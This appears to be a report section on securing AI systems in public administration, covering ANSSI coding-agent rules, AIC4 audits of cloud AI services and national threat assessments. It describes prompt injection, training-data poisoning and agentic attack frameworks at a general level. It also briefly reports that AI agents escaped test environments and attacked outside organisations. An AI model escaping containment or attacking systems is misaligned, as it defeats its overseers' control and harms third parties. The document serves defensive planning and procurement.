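R30's ban on automatic execution causes a similar problem. A coding agent typically writes code, runs it, reads the error message and corrects it, so the ban stops the agent before it can run anything. The authority could let the agent work in a disposable sandbox with invented data, no passwords and no network access except to approved packages. R30 forbids automatic execution "in the development environment", so a separate sandbox may be compatible with its wording, although ANSSI does not say so. The ban on automatic commits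 remains practical, since a developer can read the change before moving it out of the sandbox.

Other organisations add to these limits. OpenSSF (2025), an open-source security group, explains how to give assistants standing instructions on secure coding, package safety and the programming language in use. The American non-profit CIS and the industry group SAFECode extended their secure development guide to cover AI-assisted programming and the use of AI to find vulnerabilities, while keeping established engineering practices. Standing instructions take very little effort to add, but an assistant may not follow them. AI scanners add another check, though a scanner may miss the same mistakes as the assistant if their models are similar.

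Even if generated code became as safe as human code, there would still be a reason to write the six modules by hand. ANSSI and BSI want programmers to be able to work without AI after an incident, and a team that wrote its own access control can repair it when the assistant is unavailable. This argument would support a narrow version of R31 for years, whereas the concern about faulty code weakens as models improve.

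R31 is harder to apply to software that the authority buys. The German government does not plan a specific requirement for suppliers to disclose AI-generated code, mobiFlip reported in October 2026, and its standard contract terms do not require them to label it. The federal IT service provider ITZBund uses additional clauses for sensitive development. A buyer could likewise ask a supplier to name the modules that handle logins and access rights, state who wrote and reviewed them, and provide security test results. Review records and test results are easier to verify than a promise that no AI was used, because finished code does not reliably show who or what wrote it.

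## Auditing a cloud AI service against the AIC4 catalogue

A buyer can use review records and test results only if the supplier provides them. Customers of a cloud AI service cannot inspect the data centre or watch staff retrain the model, and no provider could let thousands of customers do so. Customers still have to analyse their own risks, according to BSI's questions and answers on AIC4, *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*.

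Under AIC4, an independent auditor writes one report that every customer can use. If the regional authority wanted to rent a cloud service that sorts incoming e-mails by subject before the assistant drafts replies, it would ask the provider for this report and check it against its own risk analysis.

### C5 as the base, AIC4 as the addition

C5 covers the security that any cloud service needs, such as access control, encryption, building protection and incident handling. AIC4 leaves these subjects to C5 and adds criteria for machine learning, including protection against poisoned training data. A customer therefore usually needs both reports.

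The audit firm KPMG says an AIC4 audit requires a valid C5 attestation, whereas BSI says a provider could in principle combine AIC4 with a catalogue comparable to C5. A customer who accepts another catalogue should check that it covers the same requirements as C5, because some AIC4 criteria assume that the provider already meets a C5 criterion.

Providers apply AIC4 voluntarily. BSI suggests two questions for deciding whether an audit makes sense:

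- Does the service use machine learning intensively, or in places where it could affect information security?
- Do customers need to know how the service uses machine learning in order to analyse their own risks?

AIC4 is worth considering if the answer to any of these questions is "yes". For the e-mail sorter, the authority would answer "yes" to the second, because a misfiled appeal could make a resident miss a legal deadline.

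### What the seven areas require of a provider

Cognigy's *Explainable AI* summarises the seven areas from a provider's perspective. Cognigy, a German company that sells software for chatbots and telephone bots, went through one of the first AIC4 audits.

- *Security and robustness.* A robust model keeps working properly when its inputs change or someone manipulates them. The provider has to develop tests that detect attacks, repeat them regularly and take measures against targeted attacks.
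- *Performance and functionality.* The provider defines how well the service should work, measures this and tests the model after training. AIC4 proposes measures such as accuracy, sensitivity and the error rate.
- *Reliability.* The provider needs enough resources to run the service, together with logs, backups and a procedure for investigating failures. This area partly relies on C5 criteria.
- *Data quality.* Training data has to suit the intended task, and there has to be enough of it.
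- *Data management.* The provider collects data from trusted sources, documents it, uses it only for its stated purpose and keeps unauthorised people away from it. Criterion DM-02 covers the management of access rights.
- *Explainability.* Under criteria EX-01 and EX-02, the provider analyses whether users need to understand how the model reaches its results. If they do, it takes suitable measures and records the limits of those measures.
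- *Bias.* The provider uses mathematical methods to look for systematic errors, then reduces those it finds.

A performance report that gives only accuracy can hide a serious failure. Suppose 50 of 1,000 incoming e-mails are appeals. A service that never recognises an appeal but files everything else correctly is 95% accurate, yet its sensitivity to appeals, the share of appeals it recognises, is zero. The authority would need the sensitivity figure.

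AIC4's bias area covers bias only where it affects information security, such as when a filter recognises hostile e-mails in German but misses them in Polish. BSI has no mandate to judge ethical questions, so an AIC4 report does not address whether a service treats people fairly. Nor does it address whether the provider processes personal data lawfully.

BSI says that an AIC4 report does not necessarily mean that a service's robustness, reliability or data quality suits the customer's purpose. The customer has to decide that and bears the remaining risk. Cognigy goes further, presenting AIC4 as a test of "trustworthy AI" and writing that audit firms can officially confirm the trustworthiness of AI applications.

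### How the audit works

Auditors assess services against AIC4 under ISAE 3000, an international standard accountants use to examine things other than financial statements. The provider therefore has to hire an audit firm, rather than an ordinary penetration tester, to issue the report. BSI says AIC4 audits can follow the same pattern as C5 audits. The first edition of C5, BSI's *Anforderungskatalog Cloud Computing (C5)*, already contained the main elements of that pattern: a system description by the provider, qualifications for the auditor, rules for reporting deviations and advice for customers.

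A type 1 C5 report covers whether the provider has designed suitable measures and put them in place by a certain date. A type 2 report also covers whether the measures worked over a period, which the German IT company init[ (2026)]] gives as six to 12 months. Cognigy describes the same division for AIC4, in which the auditor first examines design and implementation, then returns a few months later to check whether the processes work.

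Two C5 documents from 2026 show the difference:

| | centron | Samedi |
|---|---|---|
| Type | 1 | 2 |
| Auditor | ADVANTA | HKKG |
| Date or period | Report of 12 June 2026 | 12 May 2025 to 11 May 2026 |
| Service | "ccloud³ / Managed Cloud" | Samedi's software as a service |
| What a customer learns | The measures were suitable and in place | The measures also worked during the year |

centron's *BSI C5 Attestation Type 1* (2026) calls the attestation "unrestricted", which means that the auditor expressed no reservations. It still does not tell a customer whether staff followed the rules in the months before or after. The second document, HKKG's *Prüfungsurteil* (2026), covers C5's basic criteria, so a customer who needs the additional ones has to ask about them separately. It also ends on 11 May. An authority that signs a contract in November has no independent evidence for the six months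 in between and should ask the provider to confirm in writing what has changed.

Even a type 2 report gives "reasonable" rather than absolute assurance, because any system of controls has inherent limits, according to the audit opinion for the cloud provider CloudFerro (2026). Sampling is another reason. Suppose a provider has to check a filter every working day but forgets on ten of 250 days. An auditor who examines 25 randomly chosen days has about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one of the ten. Otherwise, the report would list no deviation although the control failed ten times.

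Each party has its own duties:

- The *provider's management* has to design suitable measures, put them into practice, monitor them and document them. It also describes the system, which sets the boundaries of the audit. If the description leaves out a component, the auditor's opinion does not cover it.
- The *auditor* collects evidence and gives an opinion with reasonable assurance. The report sets out what the auditor tested and what the tests found.
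- The *customer* has to read the report, compare it with its own use and protect whatever remains under its own control. BSI recommends asking for the AIC4 and C5 reports before signing and then regularly, for example every year.

Unlike ANSSI under SecNumCloud, BSI plays no part in the assessment. It does not choose or recommend auditors, and it neither receives nor evaluates their reports. BSI recommends requirements for auditors in the catalogue's fourth chapter, but the customer has to check whether a particular firm meets them. An accountant who is experienced in auditing access rights may know little about machine learning, so the authority should ask who carried out the AI tests and what experience they had.

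Cognigy adds that a provider usually assesses its readiness with the audit firm before the audit starts, because the auditor might otherwise discover a risk during the audit and record it in the report as an "exception". This preparation can make the service safer, because the provider fixes faults earlier, but it also gives the auditor an interest in approving what it helped prepare. BSI says that a report's value depends partly on the auditor's independence, so a customer can reasonably ask whether the firm only pointed out gaps or also designed the measures it later tested.

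### One criterion from the text to the report

AIC4 criterion SR-02, in the area of security and robustness, builds on C5 criterion OIS-06. OIS-06 requires the provider to manage its risks systematically, and SR-02 requires that risk management to cover AI-specific attacks, such as those that extract data from a model.

The provider and its figures in this example are invented. The provider's risk procedure requires staff to review AI-specific attacks before they release a new version of the e-mail sorter. Its risk register lists three such attacks. A sender could word an appeal so that the software files it as a general enquiry. People could submit false corrections that teach the next version the wrong categories. A customer could also send queries that reveal text from another customer's e-mails, if the provider trained the model on them. For each attack, the register gives a rating, the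 reasons for it, a countermeasure and the person responsible. The provider gives the auditor the procedure, the register, the minutes of the reviews and the tests behind the ratings.

For a type 1 report, the auditor would read the provider's documents, interview the people responsible and judge whether the procedure could find the relevant attacks. For a type 2 report, the auditor would also check whether staff followed the procedure. For example, if the provider released eight versions during the year, there should be eight reviews, but the auditor might find only seven because staff rushed the sixth version out without one. The auditor would also compare ratings with evidence, since a "low" rating for false corrections means little if nobody has tried submitting any.

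As the customer, the authority would find in the report the criterion, the provider's measure, the auditor's test and the result, which is that staff reviewed seven of eight versions. It could then ask whether it would have used the unreviewed sixth version, whether the provider reviewed that version afterwards and what now prevents a release without a review. A provider that admits the mistake and blocks unreviewed releases in its software may be a better choice than one whose report shows no failures because its procedure required only one review a year.

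A good result under SR-02 establishes that the provider has considered the attacks, but not how many manipulated appeals would end up in the wrong folder. For that, the authority has to look at the information on robustness, where BSI expects the provider to state the kind, extent and limits of the service's robustness. If the provider tested only spelling mistakes in English, the report contains no evidence on carefully worded appeals in French or German.

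BSI admits that researchers have not settled how far anyone can audit robustness or explainability, especially in neural networks. For explainability, much depends on how much explanation the provider decides users need, so BSI wants the report to include that decision and the reasons for it. The authority can then disagree with them. For example, a provider might consider explanations unnecessary for an e-mail sorter, while an employee who has to answer a complaint would want to know why the software classified an appeal as spam.

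### Which providers have an AIC4 report?

Three providers say or suggest that an auditor has examined their services:

- Cognigy says that the audit firm PwC audited its Cognigy.AI platform.
- Deutsche Telekom had its conversational AI service, which uses Cognigy's software, audited by PwC. T Cloud Public, Telekom's cloud business, describes the audited AI portfolio as one of the first in Germany.
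- Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Compliance* (2023) lists AIC4 and C5 among the company's German compliance programmes. The chart does not state which service the audit covered, who carried it out or for what period.

The first two audits date from AIC4's early period and share much of their technology, so they are weak evidence of wide use. Cognigy reported strong demand from companies of various sizes in May 2021, but it sells an audited product, so it had an interest in describing the audit as a success. No complete AIC4 report from any provider appears to be public. Providers often give such reports only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. BSI does not receive the reports, so it has no official register of them.

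A logo on a website is therefore only a reason to ask for the report. Alibaba Cloud's *Security compliance qualifications* (2026), a page on its AI platform, is more useful than the chart in that it covers a single product and gives the scope of each qualification. A customer needs the same precision for AIC4, because an audit of one chatbot service does not cover a language model that the provider starts selling two years later.

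Some providers may have decided that too few customers ask for AIC4 to justify the expense. C5 benefits from a legal requirement in one large market. German health-sector rules give cloud providers with gaps 12 months to plan and complete the fixes, 18 months to obtain a type 1 report and 24 months to obtain a type 2 report (KPMG, 2025). These providers must also show the plan and the evidence to the health insurers that hire them and to the supervisory authorities on request. AIC4 has no comparable deadline. The authority could create some demand by making a report a condition of its contract, but if no suitable provider has one, it would receive no bids.

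### How far AIC4 fits a language model service

BSI's *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* (2021) is intended for services that use standard machine learning and improve step by step with training data. Typical examples are models that classify images or process text and speech. LLMs also process text, so AIC4 does not exclude them. But a service that drafts e-mail replies can produce any sentence, unlike one that sorts e-mails into a known list of categories.

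| Area | What carries over to an LLM service | What the authority would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Security and robustness | Analysis of AI-specific attacks, regular tests | Direct and indirect prompt injection by name, with success rates |
| Performance | Agreed measures, tests of each version | Measures for invented facts and wrong deadlines |
| Reliability | Backups, resources, investigation of failures | Logs of the complete text that reaches the model |
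| Data quality | Checks on the provider's own training data | Evidence from the company that trained the original model |
| Data management | Sources, documentation, staff access | Each employee's rights to documents in a RAG system |
| Explainability | Analysis of what users need to understand | The documents on which an answer relies |
| Bias | Systematic errors that affect security | Differences between languages in filters and answers |

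Prompt injection fits the AIC4 criteria most easily. SR-02 refers to AI-specific attacks in general, and BSI's catalogue of generative AI risks now lists direct and indirect injection. An auditor would therefore have good reason to object if the provider of an LLM service left them out. But the result depends on the auditor's knowledge, so two providers could both pass, one after thousands of test attacks and the other after a short discussion. The authority could avoid this by asking in the contract for tests with hostile e-mails like those it expects to receive, and for the share of these attacks that succeeded.

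The performance area needs more work because accuracy and sensitivity are measured against a correct answer, and a letter can be correct in many wordings. The authority would have to choose checkable features, such as whether a draft contains the right deadline and file number. If staff check 500 drafts and find a wrong deadline in ten, the error rate is 2%, which would mean about 12 wrong deadlines a day at 600 drafts a day. That figure is more useful to the authority than a score on a public test.

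Data quality is harder to audit when one company trains the model and another sells the service. Cognigy says an AIC4 audit can also cover a service with an already trained model, such as software that recognises text in images. However, the seller may know little about the original training data, and the auditor cannot examine records the seller does not have. The authority should check the audit's scope in the report. If the scope excludes the model's developer, the authority needs separate information from the developer, for instance through the G7's software bill of materials for AI.

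BSI also says that AIC4 does not explicitly focus on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for desirable results. Developers commonly use this method to make an LLM follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, so it shapes the behaviour that matters most for security. BSI thinks parts of the criteria apply to such methods but need adapting. An auditor has to decide how to adapt them, for example by treating the people who rate the model's answers as a data source that an attacker could manipulate.

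Agents are the largest gap, because the seven areas concern a service that produces results, while an agent also acts on them. An auditor could examine the provider's risk analysis and access management closely and still not consider whether the agent may delete a mailbox, who approves a payment or how a user stops a task. Some of this is also outside the provider's control. Cognigy notes that customers of its platform design the conversations themselves and so share responsibility for the result. Similarly, the authority would write its agent's instructions, choose the documents and grant access to the mail system, and an audit of the provider cannot cover those decisions.

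Frequent model changes can also make part of an audit report outdated. If a provider replaces its LLM every three months, it will use four models during a 12-month audit period, and customers may already be using a fifth when they read the report. The auditor mostly examines the provider's procedures for testing and releasing models, which may not have changed, but the test results apply only to the old models. The contract should therefore require the provider to announce each new model in advance and supply fresh test results for it, and the authority should repeat its own tests before switching.

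An organisation can use the criteria without an auditor. For example, an authority that runs an LLM on its own servers could use the seven areas as a checklist, with its own IT department in the provider's role. Cognigy says that such users can also have their service "certified" by accredited auditors, but according to BSI, there is no certification procedure for AIC4. An auditor can give an opinion, but BSI does not issue certificates.

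### A newer C5 and an unrevised AIC4

C5, the base of the audit, has changed since 2021. When AIC4 appeared, the current edition was BSI's *Kriterienkatalog Cloud Computing C5:2020* (2020). BSI had recently updated C5 when it released its criteria for cloud autonomy in April 2026, according to heise online's *BSI defines when a cloud is truly sovereign*. According to KPMG, the new catalogue draws mainly on the planned European certification scheme for cloud services (EUCS). BSI also took account of the current version of ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for information security management, the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive and the Cloud Controls Matrix, a list of measures from the industry group Cloud Security Alliance. A provider with customers in several countries should therefore face fewer conflicting requirements.

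Some reports still use the old edition, such as centron's attestation of June 2026, which refers to C5:2020. The authority should ask which edition an auditor used and, if it was the old one, when the provider will switch to the new one.

BSI has decided not to update AIC4 because international work on criteria and test methods for AI is still changing quickly, and BSI wants AIC4 to contribute to that work and to future European certification. However, elsewhere in the same questions and answers, BSI still promises to address reinforcement learning and federated learning (training on data that stays in different places) when it revises the catalogue. The decision not to update is more specific and comes with a reason, so customers should not wait for a version of AIC4 that covers LLMs.

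BSI's newer work is in its catalogues for the federal administration and for finance. The administrative catalogue covers a system's whole life up to its decommissioning, usd reports. AIC4 covers development, testing, validation and operation. Decommissioning matters to the regional authority because an assistant it has switched off may leave behind a vector database, logs and a fine-tuned model, all of which can contain personnel data. The administrative catalogue also gives guidance on risk analysis, documentation and regular reviews.

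The finance catalogue is closer to a test manual. It contains almost 100 criteria in ten areas, according to the consultancy d-fine's *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance*. Like AIC4, it covers robustness and data quality. It also covers consent for the use of data and the reasons for choosing a particular model. The consultancy iason (2025) reports that each criterion refers to the relevant articles of the EU's AI Act, so a bank can see which legal duty a test supports. According to usd, the catalogue combines questions about procedures with technical tests, which could help auditors check whether the model works as well as whether the documents exist.

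KPMG also recommends AIC4 as a way for providers to demonstrate that their services meet the AI Act's requirements on security, robustness and governance. An AIC4 report can help as evidence, but it cannot replace the Act's own procedures. It does not cover the lawful use of personal data, and it treats bias only as a security problem. KPMG gives August 2026 as the date when the Act applies in full, but an amending law of July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

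For LLM services, auditors can use the Cloud Security Alliance's newer auditing guidelines, which cover the layers of a generative AI service, the phases in the life of an LLM and measures against AI-specific threats. An auditor using the customer version should confirm that the customer's procurement rules and contracts state what audits a supplier must undergo, and check that someone has recorded which security tasks belong to the provider. The authority could audit itself against this version before asking anything of a supplier.

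If an authority finds a provider with a current C5 type 2 report but no AIC4 report, it could ask for written answers on the seven areas and for the additions in the table above. For a large contract, it could ask the provider to have an auditor examine those additions, since ISAE 3000 does not tie auditors to a single catalogue. The provider would pass on the cost, and a small authority would probably need to share it with others that want the same service. Several authorities could put the same list of criteria in all their tenders, which would give providers a better reason to pay for the audit.

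## How the threat is described in France, Germany, Britain and the United States

National agencies' threat assessments help identify which attacks are likely, so that an auditor can check whether a provider has prepared for them. The assessments that deal with AI describe two dangers. Attackers can use AI against any computer system, even one that contains no AI, and they can attack an AI system itself. The regional authority faces both. A criminal could use a language model to find a flaw in the authority's web server, or hide an instruction in an e-mail to its assistant. Most of the alarming news of 2026 concerned the first danger, but most of ANSSI's 35 recommendations address the second.

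### France: a cautious report and a warning

When ANSSI's threat centre published its report on 4 February 2026, ANSSI knew of no cyberattack in which anyone had used AI against a French target, and of no AI system that could carry out every stage of an attack by itself. Some attacks using AI may have gone unrecognised, because investigators often cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote a phishing e-mail. ANSSI had repeatedly found websites that looked AI-generated and that hosted malicious code or collected technical data about visitors to choose victims. It apparently did not count these as AI-enabled attacks, or could not link them to French victims.

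Abroad, ANSSI described attackers who used AI for particular tasks:

- *Research and deception.* Hackers linked to Iran reportedly used Google's Gemini to research experts and organisations. North Korea's Lazarus group reportedly created false companies and employees for social networks.
- *Malicious code.* Google found a program called Promptflux that can ask Gemini to rewrite its source code every hour so that security software does not recognise it.
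- *Sorting stolen data.* Ukrainian officials said that Russian operators had used AI to search large quantities of stolen files for useful information.

ANSSI considered it harder to use AI to find new vulnerabilities. Of about 50 models researchers tested, only three produced a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, and they needed many hours. ANSSI knew of no confirmed case of attackers exploiting an AI-discovered flaw before a fix existed. Its source on the difficulty of finding such flaws dated from July 2025, so that evidence was already seven months old. ANSSI nevertheless considered it plausible that skilled attackers would automate all or nearly all of an attack in the short or medium term.

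ANSSI treated attacks on AI systems largely as possibilities, although it reported that attackers were already exploiting software package names invented by AI models. It expected the attackers to be the same kinds of people who attack ordinary systems. Its main practical concern was that an intruder who took over a poorly isolated AI system could reach the software connected to it.

By 13 May, ANSSI's director general Strubel was more worried. He told the defence committee of the French parliament that AI speeds up existing trends rather than bringing a complete break, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 67* (2026). Because AI makes flaws easier to find and exploit, he expected a significant increase in incidents in the coming years. ANSSI had not yet recorded such an increase. It handled about 1,360 incidents in both 2024 and 2025, which Strubel called a high plateau.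 Data thefts had risen by about 50%, but many claims of theft were bluff, and each one still had to be investigated.

Strubel also raised a danger that the 2024 guide does not discuss. If many organisations quickly adopt the same few models, creating what he called a monoculture, a single weakness could affect all of them. For example, if every French region used the same model for its assistant, an attacker who found wording that misled one assistant could send the same e-mail to the others. Each region might have analysed the risks of its own system soundly without noticing the shared risk.

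### Germany: a higher threat level and a new index

On 19 November 2026, BSI raised its assessment of IT security in Germany from "tense" to "tense to critical". It attributed the change to AI and exploitation attacks in its *Summary and assessment of the situation relating to IT security* (2026), which covers July 2025 to June 2026. In an exploitation attack, the attacker uses a flaw in a system reachable from the internet and does not need anyone to open an infected e-mail. Such attacks rose by 48% and scans for vulnerable systems by 57%, while the number of new malware variants spread by e-mail fell by 20%.

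BSI sees agentic AI as a powerful tool for attackers. Besides writing phishing e-mails, it can find flaws, develop exploits for them and combine several flaws into one attack. For example, an attacker might use one flaw to enter a web server and another to move from there to a file server. BSI believes AI makes both steps easier.

BSI introduced a Cyber Index to measure the IT security situation, with 2024 set at 100. Its annual report, *Die Lage der IT-Sicherheit in Deutschland 2026* (2026), covers threats, attack surface, actual attacks, damage and resilience. For example, a malicious program is a threat, and a web server is part of the attack surface. An attack occurs when the program reaches the server, and the damage depends on how resilient the server is, for instance whether it has the latest updates.

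For now, the index combines only three of the five: attack surface, attacks and damage. It therefore does not directly measure how well organisations defend themselves, and better defences affect it only if they reduce those values.

The figures in press reports can look contradictory because they cover different periods:

| Period | Index | Earlier period | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, July 2025 to June 2026 | 170 | About 113 | 50% |
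| Second quarter of 2026 | 238 | 124 in the middle of 2025 | 92% |

The news agency report *ROUNDUP/Alltagsgeräte im Visier* gives 238 as the highest value reached, and HotNews.ro's *Germania ridică aproape de „critic” nivelul de amenințare la adresa sistemelor IT* cites Reuters for the comparison with 124. The annual average better represents the whole year, while the quarterly value shows how quickly the situation was changing by the end of it.

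Neither figure measures how many attackers used AI, and some of the increase has other causes. BSI reported an average of 75,400 infected systems a day to internet providers, 89% more than a year earlier. Of these, 88% were Android devices, mostly consumer electronics such as cheap television boxes, some of which left the factory with malware installed. Higher ransom payments also pushed the index up. The average payment reached about 1.9 million dollars, although the total that victims paid fell by 8%, according to krone.at's *IT-Sicherheitslage ist „angespannt bis kritisch“*. Because part of the rise comes from a few victims paying more, it is not evidence that the average authority is in twice as much danger.

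The time between a flaw's disclosure and its first known exploitation is better evidence of AI's effect, because BSI says AI speeds up finding and writing exploits. Presse Augsburg's *BSI-Bericht* reports that this time fell from an average of 53 days to 25, and to eight days in the second quarter of 2026. Attackers had already been turning to such flaws for several years, so AI probably accounts for only part of the decline.

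French officials describe the same acceleration. Strubel said that attackers exploit about 30% of vulnerabilities within 24 hours of publication. A member of parliament at the same hearing cited ANSSI's figure that, of the vulnerabilities exploited in 2025, attackers had exploited 29% on or before the day of publication. Strubel probably also meant 30% of exploited vulnerabilities, since 30% of all the 50,000 flaws he expected in a year would be 15,000, which seems too many.

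BSI president Plattner repeated the warning in an interview published on 3 December. According to Cyprus Mail, she was now most worried about the rising frequency of attacks and said that several incidents at once could overwhelm defenders. She thought companies, authorities and critical infrastructure operators were insufficiently prepared. She also saw no reliable evidence that AI had weakened standard encryption in practice.

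BSI's data support her view that organisations are poorly prepared. In its survey, 90% of small and medium-sized companies rated their IT security as good or very good. Those that took part in a BSI risk check met on average only 55% of the minimum requirements, even though they cared enough about security to take part.

### Britain and the United States

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published Britain's main assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, on 7 May 2025. ANSSI cited it in February 2026 for the view that AI could make attacks more numerous and effective, especially against poorly secured systems. The NCSC gives its probability terms fixed numerical ranges, with "almost certain" meaning at least 95% and "unlikely" roughly 25% to 35%. ANSSI gives no such range for "plausible", which makes its forecasts harder to check afterwards.

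The NCSC judged that AI will almost certainly make parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient, and so increase the frequency and intensity of attacks. It expected a divide between organisations that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number that do not. It also expected attackers to exploit flaws sooner after disclosure, which BSI's figures have since confirmed for Germany.

The NCSC's view of autonomous attacks was close to ANSSI's. It thought fully automated, advanced end-to-end attacks were unlikely before 2027 and that skilled people would still have to take part. By late 2026 its estimate of the likelihood looked low, although an unlikely event can happen without proving the forecast wrong.

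The NCSC also warned that organisations are giving attackers another way in by increasingly connecting AI systems to their data and industrial equipment. It named direct and indirect prompt injection among the techniques used to attack these systems. It said part of the problem was that developers would almost certainly put releasing models quickly ahead of sufficient security.

The United States has no single counterpart to these reports. CISA advises civilian organisations, the National Security Agency (NSA) protects national security systems, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence publishes an annual threat assessment for Congress. The office organised much of its March 2025 assessment by state adversary, whereas German reporting starts with the kinds of attack that are increasing. The office described China as the most active and persistent cyber threat to American networks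 and wrote that China aims to overtake the United States as the leading AI power by 2030.

These documents serve different purposes, so differences in emphasis do not always mean that the agencies disagree. Their numbers cannot be ranked either, because, as Strubel told the French committee, nobody can count cyberattacks in a way that allows comparison between countries. At the 2024 Paris Olympics, ANSSI counted about 500 attacks and the International Olympic Committee counted 55 billion. ANSSI counted an attacker, a target and an effect together as one attack, while other methods count every message an attacker sends.

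### Where each country starts

The four countries agree on much of the technical danger but approach it from different directions.

| | France | Germany | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical starting point | A system that needs isolating from others | A model with weaknesses, and the people who rely on it | A supplier who should build securely | State adversaries, then suppliers who should build securely |
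| Main concern about attackers' use of AI | More attacks, more quickly | Automated discovery and use of flaws | A gap between well and poorly protected organisations | Rival states gaining an advantage |
| Foreign suppliers | Exposure to any non-European law | Manufacturers' lasting access to systems | Mainly suppliers from hostile states | Mainly suppliers from hostile states, above all China |

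ANSSI's 2024 guide, which shows France's starting point most clearly, treats an AI application first as an ordinary business application to be isolated. The threat report applies the same reasoning to a compromised system. This gives the authority's network administrators familiar tasks, but even if they completed all of them, the assistant could still give residents wrong deadlines.

BSI's catalogue of AI risks covers that failure better because it starts from the model's behaviour. The annual report covers all of German IT, so it treats AI mainly as a tool for attackers and a further part of the attack surface. An organisation that read only the annual report might buy better vulnerability scanners and overlook the hostile e-mail.

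The British and American agencies put more weight on the supplier. In November 2023, the NCSC and CISA led work on the *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, under which providers should take responsibility for their customers' security. This helps a small authority that buys a finished model, but the supplier does not control the authority's choices about documents and access rights.

These starting points are compatible. NCSC staff have argued that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and like BSI they attribute this to how the models work. The joint American and British advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks concerns how the customer uses the system.

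### Do only Europeans care about sovereignty?

European agencies are often said to stress sovereignty, and English-speaking agencies secure design. The French evidence gives some support to the claim about European agencies. At the May hearing, Strubel said that the risk of foreign interference is not purely technical and depends partly on where technology comes from. He wanted measures across Europe similar to SecNumCloud and the French rules for 5G mobile networks. He also complained that France does not always know what its digital systems consist of, so it cannot predict what would break if a supplier withdrew.

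But Strubel rejected the systematic exclusion of particular suppliers and called digital self-sufficiency an unrealistic and counterproductive illusion. French practice is also less consistent than French doctrine. Another committee member pointed out that the domestic intelligence service had renewed its contract with the American company Palantir the previous December.

Germany counts dependence on manufacturers as a security risk too. BSI warned in its 2025 annual report that manufacturers or providers could keep permanent, uncontrolled access to systems and data, particularly in cloud services, energy supply and the car industry, according to tab's *BSI-Jahresbericht* (2025). Interior minister Alexander Dobrindt called digital security a core question of state sovereignty when he presented the report. A year later, BSI attributed the higher threat level mainly to AI and exploitation attacks,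 although Presse Augsburg also mentions the geopolitical situation. BSI still addressed foreign dependence in the cloud autonomy criteria it published between the two reports, but did not cite it as a reason the situation had become worse.

The British and American governments also treat some foreign suppliers as security risks. In 2020 Britain decided, with advice from the NCSC, to remove equipment from the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G networks by the end of 2027. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than the American models it tested to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. The centre presented this as a reason for caution about foreign AI, but the result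 measures resistance to indirect prompt injection, so a buyer could use it without any view on China.

The countries differ mainly in which foreign suppliers worry them. France worries about the reach of American law. For CISA and the NSA, both that law and the leading AI companies are domestic. Britain depends on the same American companies as France, but its agencies emphasise that dependence far less and cooperate closely with American intelligence. An agency's view of dependence therefore reflects its country's alliances and industry as well as technical risk.

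ANSSI and BSI both signed the 2023 guidelines on secure AI development. At the hearing, Strubel praised the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which obliges manufacturers to build security into their products, and said that it would end the sale of connected devices with default passwords such as "1-1-1-1". European agencies can therefore rely on legislation for built-in security, which the 2023 guidelines only recommend.

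The authority therefore needs to check a supplier's nationality and its engineering separately, because a European company's assistant can still follow every hidden instruction, and a well-defended American model can become unavailable after a political dispute.

### What changed after February

ANSSI wrote in February that the threat would need regular reassessment. Within six months, a German warning contradicted part of ANSSI's report. On 3 August, BSI and Germany's domestic intelligence service, the BfV, told the newspaper *Handelsblatt* that they expected the situation to worsen. According to Towfigh Nia (2026), BSI said leading companies' models could now find vulnerabilities and exploit them without help. High costs still kept the most powerful models away from many criminals, but BSI expected this obstacle to shrink as hardware became cheaper.

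According to n-tv's *Sicherheitsbehörden warnen vor Bedrohung durch mächtige KI-Systeme* (2026), the warning came after an OpenAI agent had acted on its own. The agents that escaped from test environments that summer also attacked organisations unconnected to the tests. These cases are strong evidence that agents can carry out attacks with little human help, but weaker evidence of what criminals could do with them, because the agents belonged to AI developers with far more computing power than most gangs can afford.

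In November, BSI warned that "agentic offensive frameworks", sets of tools that let AI agents conduct attacks, had become highly developed, and named one, Artex. According to Head Topics' *BfSI warnt vor KI-Angriffen*, a summary of a heise online report, such attacks had been a reality for several months and also threatened small and medium-sized companies. There are no named victims in the summary. On 19 November, the European Commission confirmed that it had been the target of a cyberattack that used AI, according to Deutschlandfunk's *BSI-Lagebericht* (2026). The full extent was still unknown, and the confirmation does not establish whether AI ran the attack or only helped with one step.

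Hackers also disrupted supermarket refrigeration across Europe, blood banks in France and hospitals in Germany that autumn, but HotNews.ro does not report that AI was involved. ZDFheute's *BSI-Lagebericht sieht höhere Gefahr für Cyberangriffe wegen KI* reports that Plattner linked the refrigeration attacks partly to poorly protected access, a weakness attackers can exploit with or without AI.

Later evidence affected ANSSI's February findings differently:

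- *No AI-enabled attack on a French target.* The attack on the Commission hit a European institution and leaves this statement formally intact, but it makes the statement much less reassuring.
- *No system able to run a whole attack alone.* This was out of date by the summer, at least for the agents of leading AI developers.
- *AI struggles to find and exploit new flaws quickly.* BSI's August statement and its annual report contradict this.
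- *Attacks on AI systems are largely possibilities.* Most of the new evidence concerns AI as an attacker and says little about hidden instructions or poisoned data.

Defensive advice changed less than the threat assessments, partly because ANSSI's recommendations on access rights, filters and automatic actions protect an AI application whether a person or an agent attacks it. The newer evidence makes ordinary security work more urgent, especially installing updates.

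If the authority installs updates once a month, a newly disclosed flaw in its web server or vector database stays open for about 15 days on average. That would have been shorter than the average time to exploitation in BSI's previous two reporting periods, but it is almost twice the eight days measured in spring 2026. Weekly updates would reduce the average to three or four days. That is still too slow for flaws that attackers exploit within hours, so the authority also needs someone who can install an emergency update or switch the assistant off. The fallback procedure that ANSSI recommends for breakdowns makes switching it off realistic.

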